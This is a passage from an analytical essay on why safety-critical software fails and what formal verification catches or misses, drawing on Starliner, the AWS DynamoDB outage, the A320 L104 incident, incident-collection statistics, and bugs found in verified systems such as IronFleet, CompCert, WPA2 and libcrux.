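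### Boeing Starliner's first orbital test

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew to orbit in December 2019, without a crew, and was meant to dock with the International Space Station. The capsule took its mission time from the Atlas V rocket, which sets the correct time only during the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown. Starliner read the clock before that phase began, so its timer was wrong by about 11 hours. After separation, the software therefore did not carry out the manoeuvres needed at that point. The capsule could no longer reach the station and landed two days after launch.

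The first failure prompted NASA and Boeing to check the software for other phases of the flight while the capsule was still in orbit, and they found a second error. It affected the separation of the crew module from the service module, which the capsule discards before re-entry. The software had the wrong mapping for the thruster valves, which could have caused a collision in space, according to *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*. Engineers corrected the mapping before the separation.

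According to a report cited in the same article, members of NASA's safety advisory panel were surprised to learn that Boeing had not run a full end-to-end test with the Atlas V in its integration laboratory. John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, told reporters that the team had thought it more sensible to test the mission in pieces, because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. The piece that included the rocket ended when the capsule separated from it, just before the clock error began to matter. In Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*, a Boeing official conceded that more complete testing could have found the error.

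Each piece of the test could pass because each began from a state that the engineers had set up, presumably with a correct clock. The joint review team listed 61 corrective actions, including end-to-end tests with emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". An emulator stands in for missing hardware and behaves the way its builders believe that hardware behaves. If they have the valve mapping wrong, the emulator can contain the same error as the software, and a test that uses both will not reveal it.

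Nothing in NASA's account suggests that anyone had formally verified either piece of software. NASA promised to improve its "independent verification and validation", but in spaceflight that term mainly covers review and testing by a separate team. An attempt to prove the code correct would have exposed the clock error if the specification required the capsule to wait for the terminal count, but not if it only required the capsule to read the rocket's clock. NASA calls the error a coding error, but it also undertook to review the interface documents to establish the definitive source of each piece of data, which suggests some doubt about those documents too.

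### Amazon's DynamoDB outage

Many services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, depend on a database called DynamoDB. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB because DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses, returned no address for it.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep this directory up to date. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. An Enactor applies the plan to one endpoint (a name customers connect to) at a time. Three Enactors run in separate data centres and do the same work, so that one can fail without harm. An Enactor must obtain a lock before it changes an endpoint, and if another Enactor holds the lock, it waits and tries again.

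Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explained the failure in a conference talk, which survives in a machine-made transcript by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With the plan numbers he made up for illustration, it ran roughly like this:

1. The first Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it. It then fails to get a lock several times in a row and falls far behind.
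2. The Planner produces many more plans. The second Enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint.
3. The first Enactor gets its lock at last and writes plan 110 over plan 145. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result is now out of date.
4. The second Enactor starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145. One of them is plan 110, which is now in force, and the list of addresses becomes empty.
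5. Each later update has to record the current plan as a point to return to. There is no current plan, so every update fails, and engineers have to repair the directory by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The directory was restored after just over two and a half hours.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five design features that contributed to the failure, all intended to improve reliability: several Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, updates that either succeed completely or change nothing, and the record for returning to an earlier plan. Each is sensible on its own. The last two made the fault permanent, since a system that simply installed the next plan would have repaired itself quickly.

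AWS has used formal models for years. Howard said his team had many for other parts of DynamoDB but none for the system that manages its DNS. After the outage, they wrote one in TLA+, a language for models that a model checker can search. The model showed that the original design was correct. The code had drifted from that design in small details over the years, and those differences had introduced the race condition. Howard concluded that a model written at the start would not necessarily have helped.

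His team next used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code running that day. Some differences were harmless simplifications, such as the model's fixed queue of plans, whereas the real Planner runs continuously. Other differences had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code and repeated the comparison before they switched the automation back on. AWS gave this account at its own conference, it makes an AWS product look good, and outsiders have no access to the code. The admission that no model existed is easier to trust because it doesn't make the company look good.

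Outsiders also modelled the race. Younas (2025) did so with Spin, another model checker, ten days after the outage, and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on his version. A small model is enough to reproduce the race once somebody knows which two activities to include, and Younas admits that he had hindsight.

Problems continued after the DynamoDB database recovered. AWS's system for starting new virtual machines holds a lease on each physical server, and the leases had been expiring throughout the outage because renewing them required DynamoDB. When the system tried to renew them all at once, the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, until it made no progress. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They slowed the incoming work and restarted machines selectively, and restored the leases about three hours after the database recovered. AWS already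 ran tests at large scale, and has said it will add tests of this recovery.

### The Airbus A320 and the L104 software

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched nose-down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. Early press figures were lower, and AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that 15 people went to hospital. One widely repeated account said the aircraft dropped 14,500 feet in five minutes, but this was probably the crew's deliberate descent towards Tampa.

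The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between the two computers, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA.

In an alert to operators on 28 November, Airbus blamed a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104 and told operators to return to the earlier version, L103+, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. European and US regulators made the alert compulsory the same day. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that soon fewer than 100 still needed the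 change.

High-energy particles, which are more common at altitude, can flip bits in a computer's memory. Regulators have long required aircraft makers to allow for this. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Daniels (2025) describes the protection he had to provide for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, and if one copy changed, the software restored it from the other two. He guesses that the developers of L104 added a function and did not protect the data it needed. That would explain why an older version of the software is safer against a fault that starts in the hardware.

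Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, was less sure. He noticed that the European directive requires operators to "replace or modify" the computer, which could mean that the versions also differ in hardware. He suggested that L104 might instead take a new action in some state that a flipped bit can imitate. He also distrusted confident statements about which particles cause such faults, though he said he was relying on his memory of work he did decades ago. Neither man had inside information, and their messages to a mailing list of safety engineers are informed speculation.

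Investigators have been more reserved than Airbus, whose explanation involving solar radiation was widely reported in November 2025. The NTSB's preliminary report, from January 2026, mentioned a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor" and attributed that finding to Airbus's own preliminary assessment. It did not mention solar radiation. The investigation was still going on, so the omission was not a rejection, but the NTSB had not confirmed Airbus's explanation.

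If Airbus is right, the new software, the memory and the radiation interacted, perhaps along with the switch between computers. Engineers can test for this with fault injection, flipping bits on purpose while the program runs to see what the aircraft would do. Neither Airbus nor the NTSB has said which fault-injection tests L104 went through.

Nor has either said whether anyone formally verified L104. Airbus has used static analysis on the flight-control software of other models, so it is plausible. But a proof about a program normally assumes that memory returns the value the program stored there, which puts the hardware in the trusted base. A correct proof of L104 would not have covered flipped bits unless it allowed for them, for example by assuming that any one bit may change at any time and showing that the copies still give the right value.

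### Why interactions outrun tests

In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Howard said that a test of the DynamoDB code could run a million times without producing the fatal sequence. For example, if a sequence occurs by chance once in ten million runs, a million tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a service that runs the same code a million times a day will encounter it about every ten days.

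The number of possible orders also grows very quickly. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. With three processes, as with the three Enactors, there are about 5.6 trillion, and a computer that tried a thousand a second would need about 176 years to try them all. Repeating a test on a quiet machine does not cover them, because the same few orders keep recurring. Howard added that when a rare order makes a test fail, a tired engineer may press "retry", see the test pass and blame the test machine.

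Combinations of inputs and settings multiply in the same way. Ten on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. But most failures need only a few conditions at once, so testers can catch them without trying every combination. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), looked at failures in several kinds of software, from medical devices to web browsers, and found none that needed more than six conditions. For ten on/off settings, six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for any two settings. Such tests take little effort, so a team has little excuse for running none. However, they cover only the factors that someone has listed, and people seldom list the moment at which an operator presses a key.

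That limitation is hard to remove because the people who build a test rig usually share the system designers' assumptions about the world, and more runs on such a rig only add confidence in those assumptions. AECL's engineers did not think of typing speed as an input. Boeing tested each phase of Starliner's mission from a sensible starting point. Nobody ran the Ariane 5 trajectory because everyone trusted the old one. Amazon's engineers had practised for a day when updates stopped, but with tools that needed a working Enactor, which was the component that failed.

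Model checking can cover sequences of events that are too numerous to test, at least when the model is small enough to search, so it would have suited the Therac-25 and the DynamoDB race. It does much less to expose mistaken assumptions that designers and testers share. Someone still has to decide that the model should include an operator who corrects a typing error within eight seconds, or a crew that descends despite a TCAS instruction to climb, and has to update the model when the code changes.

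## Incident collections: how often each cause appears

Several researchers and agencies have counted how often each cause occurs in collections larger than the nine failures described so far. Engineers often infer from these counts that most software failures come from bad requirements and few from coding errors. If so, proving that code matches its specification would prevent only a small share of failures.

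### The main collections

The most detailed collection comes from NASA. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* extends Prokop's earlier collection from 47 incidents to 55. Two teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books and journals for cases. Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents, and six are well-known failures from medicine and commerce. The teams asked the same questions about each incident, such as where the error arose and whether extra code could have prevented it.

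The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, which can fail through their hardware as well as their software. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition, so all the incidents are more than 30 years old. The percentages below come from FMLink's summary, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*.

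Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied safety-related errors that engineers found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to weaknesses in the development process.

In *Computer-related accidental death*, MacKenzie (1994) grouped deaths under physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction. He considered his data insufficient and found that a design fault was rarely the only cause of a death.

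*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report on making software trustworthy, includes a general judgement about the causes of failures.

| Collection | What it covers | How it sorts failures | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokop | 55 incidents, 1962 to 2023, mostly aerospace | Where the error arose | Code or logic 58%, configurable data 16%, sensor input 15%, commands 11% |
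| Prokop, same incidents | | Separate questions about each incident | Wrong output 85%, no output 15%; code absent 40%; programming error 18%; not reasonably foreseeable 16% |
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents, up to 1995 | Stage at which the primary cause arose | Specification 44%, changes after commissioning 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, installation and commissioning 6% |
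| Lutz | Safety-related errors found in testing: 87 on Voyager, 122 on Galileo | Type of fault in the program | Function present but wrong: 52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo |
| MacKenzie | Accidental deaths related to computers | Physical cause, software error, human-computer interaction | A design fault is rarely the sole cause |
| National Research Council | Software failures in general | Bugs, requirements, human factors | Requirements the largest class, bugs a "tiny proportion" |

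Prokop's abstract gives the share of programming errors as 16 per cent, but her table lists ten among 55 incidents, or 18 per cent. A NASA bulletin about the data (2023) also gives 18 per cent.

### How well the figures support the claim about requirements

HSE's count supports the claim most directly, because specification is its largest category, at 44 per cent, or 15 of 34 incidents. But HSE published these incidents as case studies, to show that obvious defects could have been prevented. Even if it had drawn them at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent.

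HSE's specification category probably also covers more than software specifications. An early tally of incident reports available to HSE attributed a little over 10 per cent to poor functional requirements and, separately, over 30 per cent to poor safety integrity, which covered systems that lacked a back-up or a safety device. If the later category combines the two, as the totals suggest, most of its failures would be about how much protection the plant needed rather than what the program should compute.

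Absent code and missing requirements overlap only partly, though Prokop accepts that one could read her figure for the first as a measure of the second. A programmer can leave out code that the specification asks for, or write code for something the specification omits.

Her own example is the F-22 fighter, whose navigation and communication systems crashed in 2007 when aircraft crossed the International Date Line. She asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. A formal specification could have exposed the error without mentioning the date line. If it had required the computed position to be correct at every longitude, any proof attempt would have had to cover 180 degrees and would have failed there. So whether a requirement counts as missing depends partly on how generally engineers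 state the others.

How often each cause appears also depends on how far back the analyst traces the error. About half of the errors in Lutz's data were behavioural faults, in which the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. Lutz found that the main human error behind these faults was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind. The same error can therefore count as a fault in the code, which sounds like something a proof would catch, and as a requirements problem, and both descriptions are accurate. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to start with inadequate requirements and other errors with the design. She recommended using formal specification techniques alongside ordinary language.

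The National Research Council makes the strongest claim on the weakest data. The National Academies' summary of its report defines bugs as code errors that make a program fail to meet its specification, and says that "only a tiny proportion of failures" come from them. Yet the Council also complains that there is no coherent source of information about software failures, and asks for repositories of accident reports detailed enough to show trends. Lecture slides from York University put the share of failures caused by bugs at 3 per cent, with no source beside the number. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, is more careful and writes only that there is "good reason to think" most failures have other causes.

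### How much depends on the coder

Prokop repeatedly describes her categories as subjective, and Ariane 5 could fit more than one of them. She classes it as a programming error with no code missing, but it could equally count as a requirements error, because the requirements omitted the rocket's trajectory, or as missing code, because the conversion was unprotected.

She classes the 737 MAX crashes as an "unknown-unknown", a situation the project team could not reasonably have foreseen even though they did everything they should have. This classification is hard to accept, given the warning from Boeing's test pilot.

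The shares also changed between the two editions of the data. In August 2023 Prokop put absent code at 30 per cent of 47 incidents, or about 14. By September NASA was reporting 40 per cent of 55, or 22. If the teams only added eight incidents, all eight must have involved absent code. Otherwise, they reclassified some of the earlier ones.

Coders also depend on what the investigators wrote down. In her work on spacecraft accidents, Leveson found that several reports implicated the software but never examined how it had been developed. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* reviews the quantitative studies and argues that people also need a qualitative understanding of each accident.

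Prokop found that none of the 55 incidents came from a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system. Thin investigations could have missed such causes, since a compiler error is hard to notice unless someone looks for it. Even with perfect investigations and a random sample, finding none in 55 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 5 per cent. Still, the result is some evidence that the tools in the trusted base cause far fewer accidents than the specification does.

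### What the collections leave out

Incident collections contain the failures their compilers hear about. Neumann (2015) warned that many recent cases were missing from *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, one of the best-known lists, because it had become so laborious to maintain. A regulator receives reports of medical device failures, but the reports are patchy. Older US studies linked about 8 per cent of device recalls to software, while by one estimate only about one device failure in 40 was reported.

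None of these collections gives the number of similar systems that ran without trouble, so they cannot yield a failure rate. Prokop's table does not record whether software was formally verified, but suppose that two of her 55 incidents had involved verified software. That would be encouraging if a third of all such systems were verified, and alarming if only one in a thousand were. MacKenzie pointed out that computers make people safer in many settings, such as automated factories, and that a count of deaths leaves out the deaths that computers prevent.

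Counting deaths instead of incidents can also greatly change each cause's share. The seven fatal entries in Prokop's table total 403 deaths. Three of those entries are programming errors (the Therac-25, a Patriot missile battery and an infusion pump), and they account for 33 deaths, or 8 per cent. Without the 737 MAX's 346 deaths, the same three would account for 58 per cent.

### The survivor effect

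The errors that cause accidents are the ones that earlier checks missed. *Persistent Software Errors* separates errors that developers find quickly and cheaply from those that survive review and debugging and remain in the software in use. Most tests compare a program with its specification, so they are much better at catching coding errors than errors in the specification itself.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A project starts with 900 coding errors and 100 specification errors. Review and testing remove 99 per cent of the coding errors and half of the specification errors, which leaves 9 and 50. The share of specification errors has risen from 10 to 85 per cent. If review and testing had removed only 90 per cent of the coding errors, 90 would remain, and the share of specification errors would be 36 per cent.

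A high share of specification errors among accidents may therefore mean that the checks on the code worked, and it is no reason to relax them. The value of a proof also depends on the testing that came before it. In the example, removing every remaining coding error would cut the total by 15 per cent after the good testing and by 64 per cent after the poor testing.

The effect may partly explain why about half of the errors Lutz studied were behavioural faults, while Prokop classed fewer than a fifth of the incidents she studied as programming errors. Lutz's data came from testing, before that filtering was complete, and most of Prokop's came from software in use. They used different categories, so the comparison is loose.

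### How many incidents a proof could have prevented

None of these collections shows how many incidents a proof of the code against its existing specification would have prevented. Prokop's table allows a rough inference, though she does not make it herself. Such a proof would most likely have prevented incidents in which the error arose in the code or logic and no code was missing. These account for 18 incidents, or 33 per cent of the total. Only seven of the 18, or 13 per cent of the total, also count as programming errors.

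Two of those seven cases are themselves doubtful. For Ariane 5, a proof would probably have passed if it had assumed Ariane 4's velocities. The Patriot's rounding error grew the longer the system ran, so a proof would have exposed it only if the specification stated how long the system had to stay accurate. Without these two, five incidents remain, or 9 per cent. A reasonable guess is therefore that a proof could have prevented between a tenth and a third of the incidents.

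The guess could be too low, because some of the 22 incidents involving missing code may have violated a written requirement. CryoSat-1, a satellite lost because of a missing command, could be one. The guess could also be too high, because the 18 candidates include Starliner's clock error, which a proof might not have caught.

The share appears similar or smaller in HSE's figures. Only five of its 34 incidents fall under design and implementation, and some of those may have been hardware faults. Another seven came from changes after commissioning. A proof might have caught some of these too, but only if the engineers had repeated it after each change. Testing had already found the Voyager and Galileo errors, so a proof would have helped by finding them earlier.

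## Bugs and losses in software that had been formally verified

Faults later found in formally verified programs and protocols provide more direct evidence than incident collections, which allow only a guess at what proofs would have prevented. Known cases include research systems that store data on several computers, a compiler, the protocol that protects Wi-Fi, cryptographic libraries, and a digital token exchange that lost more than $100 million.

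### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to agree on shared data even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The rules they follow to reach agreement are called a protocol, and these protocols are hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved that their code followed such a protocol.

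IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were research prototypes. The first two keep copies of a service on several machines, so that clients seem to deal with one reliable server. Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means that anyone who can read an effect (such as an answer) can also read its cause (the question).

The researchers read the code and the specifications, and checked for faults that they knew from other systems. They also ran the programs with a tool that repeated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

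| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The connecting code links the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 bugs found in this code could crash or hang a server. None of the 11 were in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. The researchers did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the proof tools, so the table cannot show how reliable those parts of the trusted base are.

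The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require the server to recognise repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, because it cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost. If the server treats the repeat as a new request, a single instruction to add 1 to a counter could add 2. IronFleet's program did recognise repeats, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that it no longer did, and it still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a counter and proved, with the same tool, that one instruction could take the counter to any value.

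The developers replied that they had known about this. They had promised linearizability, meaning that each request appears to take effect at a single instant between when it is sent and when it is answered. In their view, that promise does not cover repeated requests, and an application can filter them out itself. They added a comment to the source code to make the limit clear. The downloadable server worked properly, so the specification gap had caused no failure. But verification would not have warned a programmer who later broke the filter by accident.

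In Chapar, by contrast, a bug in the connecting code made the running system return wrong results. The researchers produced it with this sequence:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key.
3. The network delivers A's first message again, and a server stores "NA" a second time.
4. Client C, which uses that server, reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where the request should be.

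Chapar's algorithm and proof both assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder messages. Before applying an update, each server checked that it had already applied everything the update depended on, but an old message passes that check easily. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if communication behaves as their model states. That is correct, but they had chosen UDP, which does not behave that way.

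Together, two of IronFleet's tool bugs caused its build program to accept every program as verified, even one that asserted a plain falsehood, and to produce an executable from it. The package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build program then read a line reporting that the verifier had found zero errors, and stopped before the line that reported the crash. None of the serious tool bugs were in the parts that do the logical reasoning.

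One of Verdi's crashes happened while verified code was running. A function that lists the entries a slow server has missed calls itself once for each entry. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function used up the memory set aside for such calls. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to build it. Fonseca and colleagues count this bug under the connecting code because they attribute it to the function's runtime environment, but it could reasonably be called a failure of the verified code.

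The researchers also sampled 555 confirmed bug reports, from March 2015 to March 2016, for four unverified distributed systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers chose not to compare total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users. The comparison of protocol bugs is only moderately strong evidence. Two of the four unverified systems had just one protocol bug that year, so the absence of any in the three verified prototypes could be partly luck. However, the researchers spent eight months deliberately looking for bugs in the prototypes, which is a harder test than most prototypes receive.

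A proof of the protocol would cover few of the bugs in the same sample. Of the 555 bugs, 12 (about 2 per cent) were protocol bugs, 230 were in the code that stores data on each machine, and 160 were in management tools.

Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK to test the parts that proofs leave out. It repeats and reorders messages, runs the connecting code without the verified program, and gives the verifier programs it should reject. To test specifications, it disables pieces of a program at random and checks whether the result still passes verification. A pass suggests that the specification does not require the missing piece. In three IronFleet functions, PK needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to remove the filter for repeated messages. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the memory failure in Verdi, for example, because it does not measure how much memory verified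 code uses. The researchers designed PK after finding these bugs, so its detection rate is weak evidence of how it would do on a new system.

### CompCert under random testing

The CompCert compiler translates C programs into processor instructions, and its developers proved that these instructions behave as the C program prescribes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

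Because nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, the Utah researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. The method works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids constructions that the C standard leaves undefined.

Fonseca and colleagues report that more than 325 bugs were found, 11 of them in CompCert. Some of the 11 made CompCert produce wrong instructions. These bugs were in the front end, which reads the source code and prepares it for translation. The proofs did not cover the front end at the time.

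Another fault was in the model of the PowerPC processor that the developers used in their proofs. Some PowerPC instructions contain a number that must fit into 16 bits, but the model set no limit. As a result, when a program needed a very large block of memory, CompCert produced an instruction that the real processor does not have. The proofs could not rule this out, because a proof about machine code is reliable only if its description of the machine is accurate. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the error was visible at once.

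Optimisation passes rewrite a program to make it faster. The Utah researchers found errors in these passes in all the other compilers they tested, but after about six years of processor time they had found none in CompCert's, which the proofs covered. CompCert optimises less aggressively than the big compilers, so it has fewer places for such errors. But optimisation is easy to get wrong, and this result remains some of the best evidence that proofs keep bugs out of the code they cover.

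### A Wi-Fi handshake that reinstalled its key

The model behind a proof can also leave out a step. In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK) on WPA2, the protocol that then protected nearly all secure Wi-Fi networks.

When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side be sure of the other's identity. The proof covered a model of the protocol, not the software in any phone or laptop.

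The attack goes as follows:

1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and begins to encrypt. It gives each packet a number, which it must never use twice with the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again, as the standard requires.
3. The device installs the same key again and sets the packet number back to its starting value.
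4. The next packets carry numbers that the device has already used with this key.

The encryption combines each packet p with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the packet number. If two packets are encrypted with the same key and number, the attacker sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Combining these with ⊕ cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂. An attacker who can guess the first packet, which is often easy with standard network traffic, can then read the second.

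The attacker never learns the key, and both sides still know whom they are dealing with, so the two proved properties hold throughout the attack. The model had no step in which a device installs a key, so nobody could use it to check what happens when a device installs one twice. The requirement was that outsiders cannot read the traffic, which depends on more than keeping the key secret.

The effects varied with small details of the software. Some versions of Android and Linux erased the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested. When they received the third message again, they installed an all-zero key, which made their traffic trivial to decrypt. Windows and Apple's iOS departed from the standard by not accepting a repeated third message. This protected them from this form of the attack, though not from a related one on the key for group messages. They were safer on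 this point, but an attempt to prove that they followed the standard would have failed.

### HACL\* and its nine-year record

HACL\*, the verified cryptographic library described earlier, has been in use since 2017, and Firefox and Linux include code from it. Its developers write the algorithms in F\*, a language for programs and proofs, and prove them correct against mathematical specifications. A tool then translates the result into C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the library's record and is an insider's account, since Bhargavan worked closely on HACL\*.

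According to Bhargavan, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the proofs and the code they had already verified. More often, users found bugs when they ran the library on kinds of computer that the project did not test. These bugs were in the unverified C code that adapts the library to different machines, for example in its handling of the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number. This code has about 1,800 lines, compared with some 135,000 that the tools generate from verified sources, so a little over 1 per cent of the code contained most of the known bugs.

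Bhargavan concludes that verification lets reviewers concentrate on a small part of the code. The record supports him, but few outsiders can judge whether the specifications of cryptographic algorithms are right. The developers themselves found the two specification errors.

### The dispute over libcrux

Bhargavan published his account during a quarrel. He co-founded Cryspen, a Paris company that develops libcrux, a newer cryptographic library written in the programming language Rust. Libcrux includes ML-KEM, which is used to agree on keys, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Both should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The messaging service Signal uses libcrux's ML-KEM code.

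In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer at Symbolic Software, began publishing faults in libcrux and hpke-rs, both Cryspen libraries. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine are in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

One of the nine made libcrux compute wrong results on some processors, which caused real decryption failures in Signal's protocol. Bhargavan took the blame. He had written a substitute for a special processor instruction, but the machines he tested the library on never used the substitute. Another fault was in hpke-rs, which numbered messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the library reused numbers with the same key, the same mistake that KRACK caused in Wi-Fi devices.

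Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen, explains three of the four faults in specifications and proofs. The simplest is a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round by adding half the divisor before a division that drops the remainder, so the right formula is

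⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Someone had apparently copied that constant from the compression formula, where it is correct because the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the specification gives ⌊4993/16⌋ = 312, while the standard gives ⌊3337/16⌋ = 208. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by writing that the two disagree on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses. With d = 11, they agree on more than two thirds of the inputs, including 0.

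The specification had contained the wrong formula since August 2024, but the Rust program used the right one. The tool did not catch the mismatch because the build settings made it accept this part without checking it. A proof attempt would have failed and exposed the error, since a sound tool cannot prove that a program returning 208 returns 312. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken when it argues that completed proofs would have shown the program correct against the wrong definition.

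The other two faults in the post went unnoticed for the same reason. The specification of encryption omitted a step in the program that converts between two representations of a polynomial. A supporting lemma stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. Slow proofs, including the proof of this lemma, were off by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic check that switched them on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

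Symbolic Software (2026) later reported the fourth fault, an axiom in the ML-DSA proofs that describes a multiplication instruction incorrectly. A proof that depends on a false axiom does not guarantee its conclusion, even if the tool checks every step.

In his reply of 12 February, Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts and stressed that libcrux was a pre-release library and that not all of it had proofs. He also promised clearer documentation. Symbolic Software published its post about the specifications after this reply, and complained in it that he had ignored the reused numbers in hpke-rs and three other faults.

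Whether that post refutes Bhargavan's statement depends on what "verified code" means. If it means the program that runs, the two wrong specifications do not refute the statement, because Symbolic Software itself says that the program was right in both cases. But a user who reads "verified" on a status page will assume that someone has run the proof. For the modules in question, no one had run it, and this is the more damaging part of the criticism.

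Cryspen made some concessions. It issued a security advisory for libcrux on the day of Bhargavan's reply (Cryspen, 2026) and another for hpke-rs a day later (Cryspen, 2026). Both credit Kobeissi with reporting some of the faults. Cryspen now promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that Bhargavan told the news site The Register in March that "we did not do great with these advisories". The blog, which takes Kobeissi's side, also reports that Cryspen continued to deny that its verified code had any bugs.

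Both parties have money at stake. Cryspen sells verified cryptography, while Symbolic Software sells security audits and has released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its corrections and then adopted them a few days later. Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer whose bug report started the affair, found Kobeissi's handling of it neither proportionate nor in good faith, according to Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*. The technical findings depend much less on whom one believes, since the code is public and the rounding error takes a minute to check by hand.

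The tools that translate Rust into F\* are part of the trusted base too. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five examples of code that compiles, passes its tests and goes through the translator without a warning, yet contains a security gap. Proving properties of the machine code itself removes the need to trust a translator or compiler, but the proofs still rely on a trusted base. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports such proofs for Signal's own library, and they depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description.

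### Balancer

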